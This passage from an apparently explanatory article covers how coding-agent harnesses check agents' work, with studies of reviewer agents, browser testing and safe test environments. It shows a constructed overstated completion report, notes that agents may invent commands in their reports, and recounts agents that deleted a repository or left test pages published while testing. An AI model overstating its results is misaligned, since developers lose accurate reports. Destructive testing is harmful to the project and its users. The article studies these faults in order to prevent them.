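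The experiment measured the review as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the rule about using the real route contributed. In some of the other designs, the agent itself received a very similar rule. One message, sent when the agent tried to stop, told it to run its changes where a user would encounter them and to write "unverified" if it couldn't. Depending on how the harness delivered the message, scores changed by +2.6 or +4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 or +1.5 on SWE-bench. All of the review designs improved scores by more. A fresh reviewer probably matters more than the wording of the rule, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the critic also had much longer instructions and was always a different model from the agent.

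Meiklejohn had a similar experience with written rules. The instructions for the concert app told Claude, in bold, to write a test for every new thing a user could do, but none of the 113 tests it then wrote covered posting. Posting probably existed before the rule, so Claude may have followed the rule as written.

The researchers also tested 18 visual tasks, such as games and an interactive sales chart. People compared the results with and without a check, not knowing which was which. For the initial instructions and the reminders, losses outnumbered wins by 3.2 percentage points. With independent review, wins outnumbered losses by 13.2 to 23.8 points.

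Some of these reviews required the critic to look at the page and operate it, which raised the margin from 21.2 to 23.8 points when the critic saw only the agent's changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 points when it also saw the agent's whole session. These results come closest to isolating the effect of making a reviewer use the product, and they suggest that it helps, though how much is uncertain.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers chose about 30 tasks from each benchmark, partly by how often models solved them, and tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Results also varied between models and benchmarks. One review design raised Kimi's score by 17.2 points on SWE-bench but lowered it by 1.2 on Terminal-Bench. In the standard design, the harness accepts the agent's revised work without a second review. Allowing a second round raised the average on Terminal-Bench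 from 62.7% to 65.6%, and allowing four rounds raised it to 66.1%.

### Ninety copies of one application

Giving the coding agent a browser may not help much. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) reports 90 runs in which agents built the same web application from the same detailed specification. The application was a board for team meetings, where people move cards between columns and see each other's changes immediately. One person tested each finished version and recorded which of 14 criteria it met on the first attempt.

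Claude Opus 4.7 used Playwright in every run where it was available. Mehta also varied the model's reasoning effort. The table shows how many of the six runs in each group met all 14 criteria at the first attempt, and the median cost per run.

| Reasoning effort | Without Playwright | With Playwright |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 of 6, $3.06 | 3 of 6, $4.34 |
| Extra high | 6 of 6, $3.33 | 6 of 6, $5.59 |

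Playwright raised the cost by 42% at the lower setting and 68% at the higher one, mostly because the model had to reread a session that screenshots and tool results had made much longer. Extra effort was better value for money. When 12 further runs that used a long prompt about visual design are included, extra effort raised the share of perfect first attempts from 28% to 89% and the median cost by between 9% and 29%.

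The browser helped so little mainly because most of the failures kept the application from starting, so there was no page to open. Of the 100 first-attempt failures across all 90 runs, 40 were in building or starting the application in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs. Another 15 were in starting it on a developer's own machine. A frequent cause was a database module that wouldn't compile inside the container.

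Mehta concludes that developers should match the remedy to the fault, and mentions that a test of the container could have caught many of these failures. The specification called for an application that people host themselves, so the user's path starts with building and starting the container. A browser test begins only after those steps.

The study is less convincing on whether the browser helps with faults that a user can see. With Opus 4.6, such faults appeared in three of seven runs with Playwright and one of seven without, but these are too few runs to draw a conclusion from. Mehta describes the agents' use of the tool as "passive screenshot verification", so they may have looked at pages more than they operated them. At the higher effort setting, all six runs without Playwright were already perfect, so the tool could not improve on them.

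The benefit of extra effort has limits too. When the instructions included a paragraph asking for a polished design, only one of six runs was perfect at either setting. Mehta's study also used only one application and one grader, and it did not randomly assign runs to settings.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Opus 4.7 could nearly build the meeting board on its own, averaging 41.3 points out of 42, whereas the game maker was at the edge of what Opus 4.5 could do. Anthropic also used a separate agent as the evaluator, with a list of things to try. Even thorough browser tests check only what their author thought of. In Ma and colleagues' study, agents passed nearly all the browser tests without delivering a usable library.

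### Making the full test easy to run

If an agent needs eight commands and a password to try the export button, it has a reason to call the export code directly instead. Anthropic advises developers to combine such steps into a single command. For the export feature, one command could start the database, queue, worker and server, create a test user with a few orders, and open a browser with that user logged in. For user interface work, Anthropic considers it crucial that the agent can see the result, through a browser tool or screenshots.

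The command should start the same programs with the same settings as the real application wherever possible. If it replaces the queue with a mock to save time, the agent won't notice that the date arrives as text, even though it clicks a real button.

People who build harnesses can also test whether an agent has the right habits. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tests that look at the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. One example test asks an agent about the current weather and checks that it searched the web. A similar test could give an agent a small web feature to build and fail it if it reported success without opening a browser. The test would also need to check what the agent did in the browser.

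### The same work reported twice

None of these remedies guarantees a full test, so the completion report still matters. Suppose the agent has written all the code for "Export my data". It has run 14 unit tests, which use a mock queue, and has called the export function from a script for account 4127. It has not started a worker or opened a browser. An overstated report might read:

> The "Export my data" feature is complete. Users can now click the button on their account page and download a file with all their data. I tested the export and all 14 tests pass.

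The last sentence is true, but it makes the first two look better supported than they are. An accurate report on the same work ties each claim to a command and its result:

> I have written the code for "Export my data", but I have not yet tried it as a user would.
>
> | Claim | What I ran | Result |
> |---|---|---|
> | The export function builds a file | `node try-export.js 4127`, on the development database | A file with the account's 3 orders |
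> | The server creates an export job | `npm test` | 14 tests passed, using a mock queue |
>
> I have not tested the button, the real queue, the worker, the download link, or accounts with many orders.
>
> You can test the rest by running `npm run dev` and `npm run worker`, logging in as the test user, clicking the button and opening the file.

The second report takes longer to read, but the developer knows to click the button next, and a reviewer can compare the report with the transcript. The critic in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* must return its findings in a similar form, giving a verdict for each requirement, the check it ran and the result.

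The result column should name exactly what the agent observed. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* makes this point about sitemaps, which list a website's pages for search engines. A search engine may accept the sitemap without indexing a page, and it may index the page without showing it in search results. Similarly, "the server accepted the request", "the worker built the file" and "the page showed the link" are three different results, and an agent that has seen only the first shouldn't report the third.

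An agent could still put an invented command in the table. A harness can prevent this by copying commands and output from its own record instead of letting the model retype them. A program such as FaithDetector, which found 87% of unfaithful claims in its test, could then check the wording of each claim against that record.

The "not tested" line is harder to check, because an agent can list only the gaps it has identified. If it has not come across `worker.js`, it won't mention that the export job might be missing from that file. A feature list written beforehand helps because the agent can report every step it has not carried out, even if it can't predict what might go wrong. These advantages follow from how the format works, but none of the studies has measured whether it makes agents' reports more accurate.

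### When the full test is not safe to run

Sometimes an agent shouldn't follow the user path to its end. Testing a "Pay now" button could charge a real card, and testing "Delete my account" could destroy a real customer's data. Even testing the export could e-mail a link to a customer who never asked for one.

Tests can also damage the work they are supposed to check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* describes a task in which agents had to set up a server that publishes web pages from a code repository. Two models passed without added instructions to check their work, but failed with them. Qwen3.7-Max, told to test its work properly, deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the pages. It rebuilt the setup but still failed the task. Kimi K2.7 Code, asked to check its work again before finishing, failed because it published test pages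 and left them there.

The critic in that study was therefore told never to change the work and to keep its own test files in a temporary folder. That protects the project's files, but a test can still make a payment or send an e-mail, and deleting the folder won't undo either. It is safer to give the agent only test-environment passwords and keys, so that it can't charge a real card even if it misreads its instructions.

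Payments are usually tested in the payment company's test mode, which accepts made-up card numbers and moves no money. The agent can click the real button and follow the order through to the confirmation page. To test deletion, it can create an account in a separate copy of the application, delete it, and check that only that account is gone. It can test an export on an invented customer with 200,000 orders, which is a harder test than most real accounts would be.

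Some links remain untested. The live application has its own payment key and its own address for the payment company's messages, and either could be wrong. If the agent has permission to read the live settings, it can check that they exist, but that doesn't show that a payment will go through. Someone with the authority to spend the money can make one small purchase after the release and refund it. Until then, the agent's report should keep the two environments apart:

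> I bought one item in test mode with a test card, and the order appeared as paid after I reloaded the page. I haven't tested live payments because I have no live key. Could you make one small live purchase and refund it before you announce the feature?
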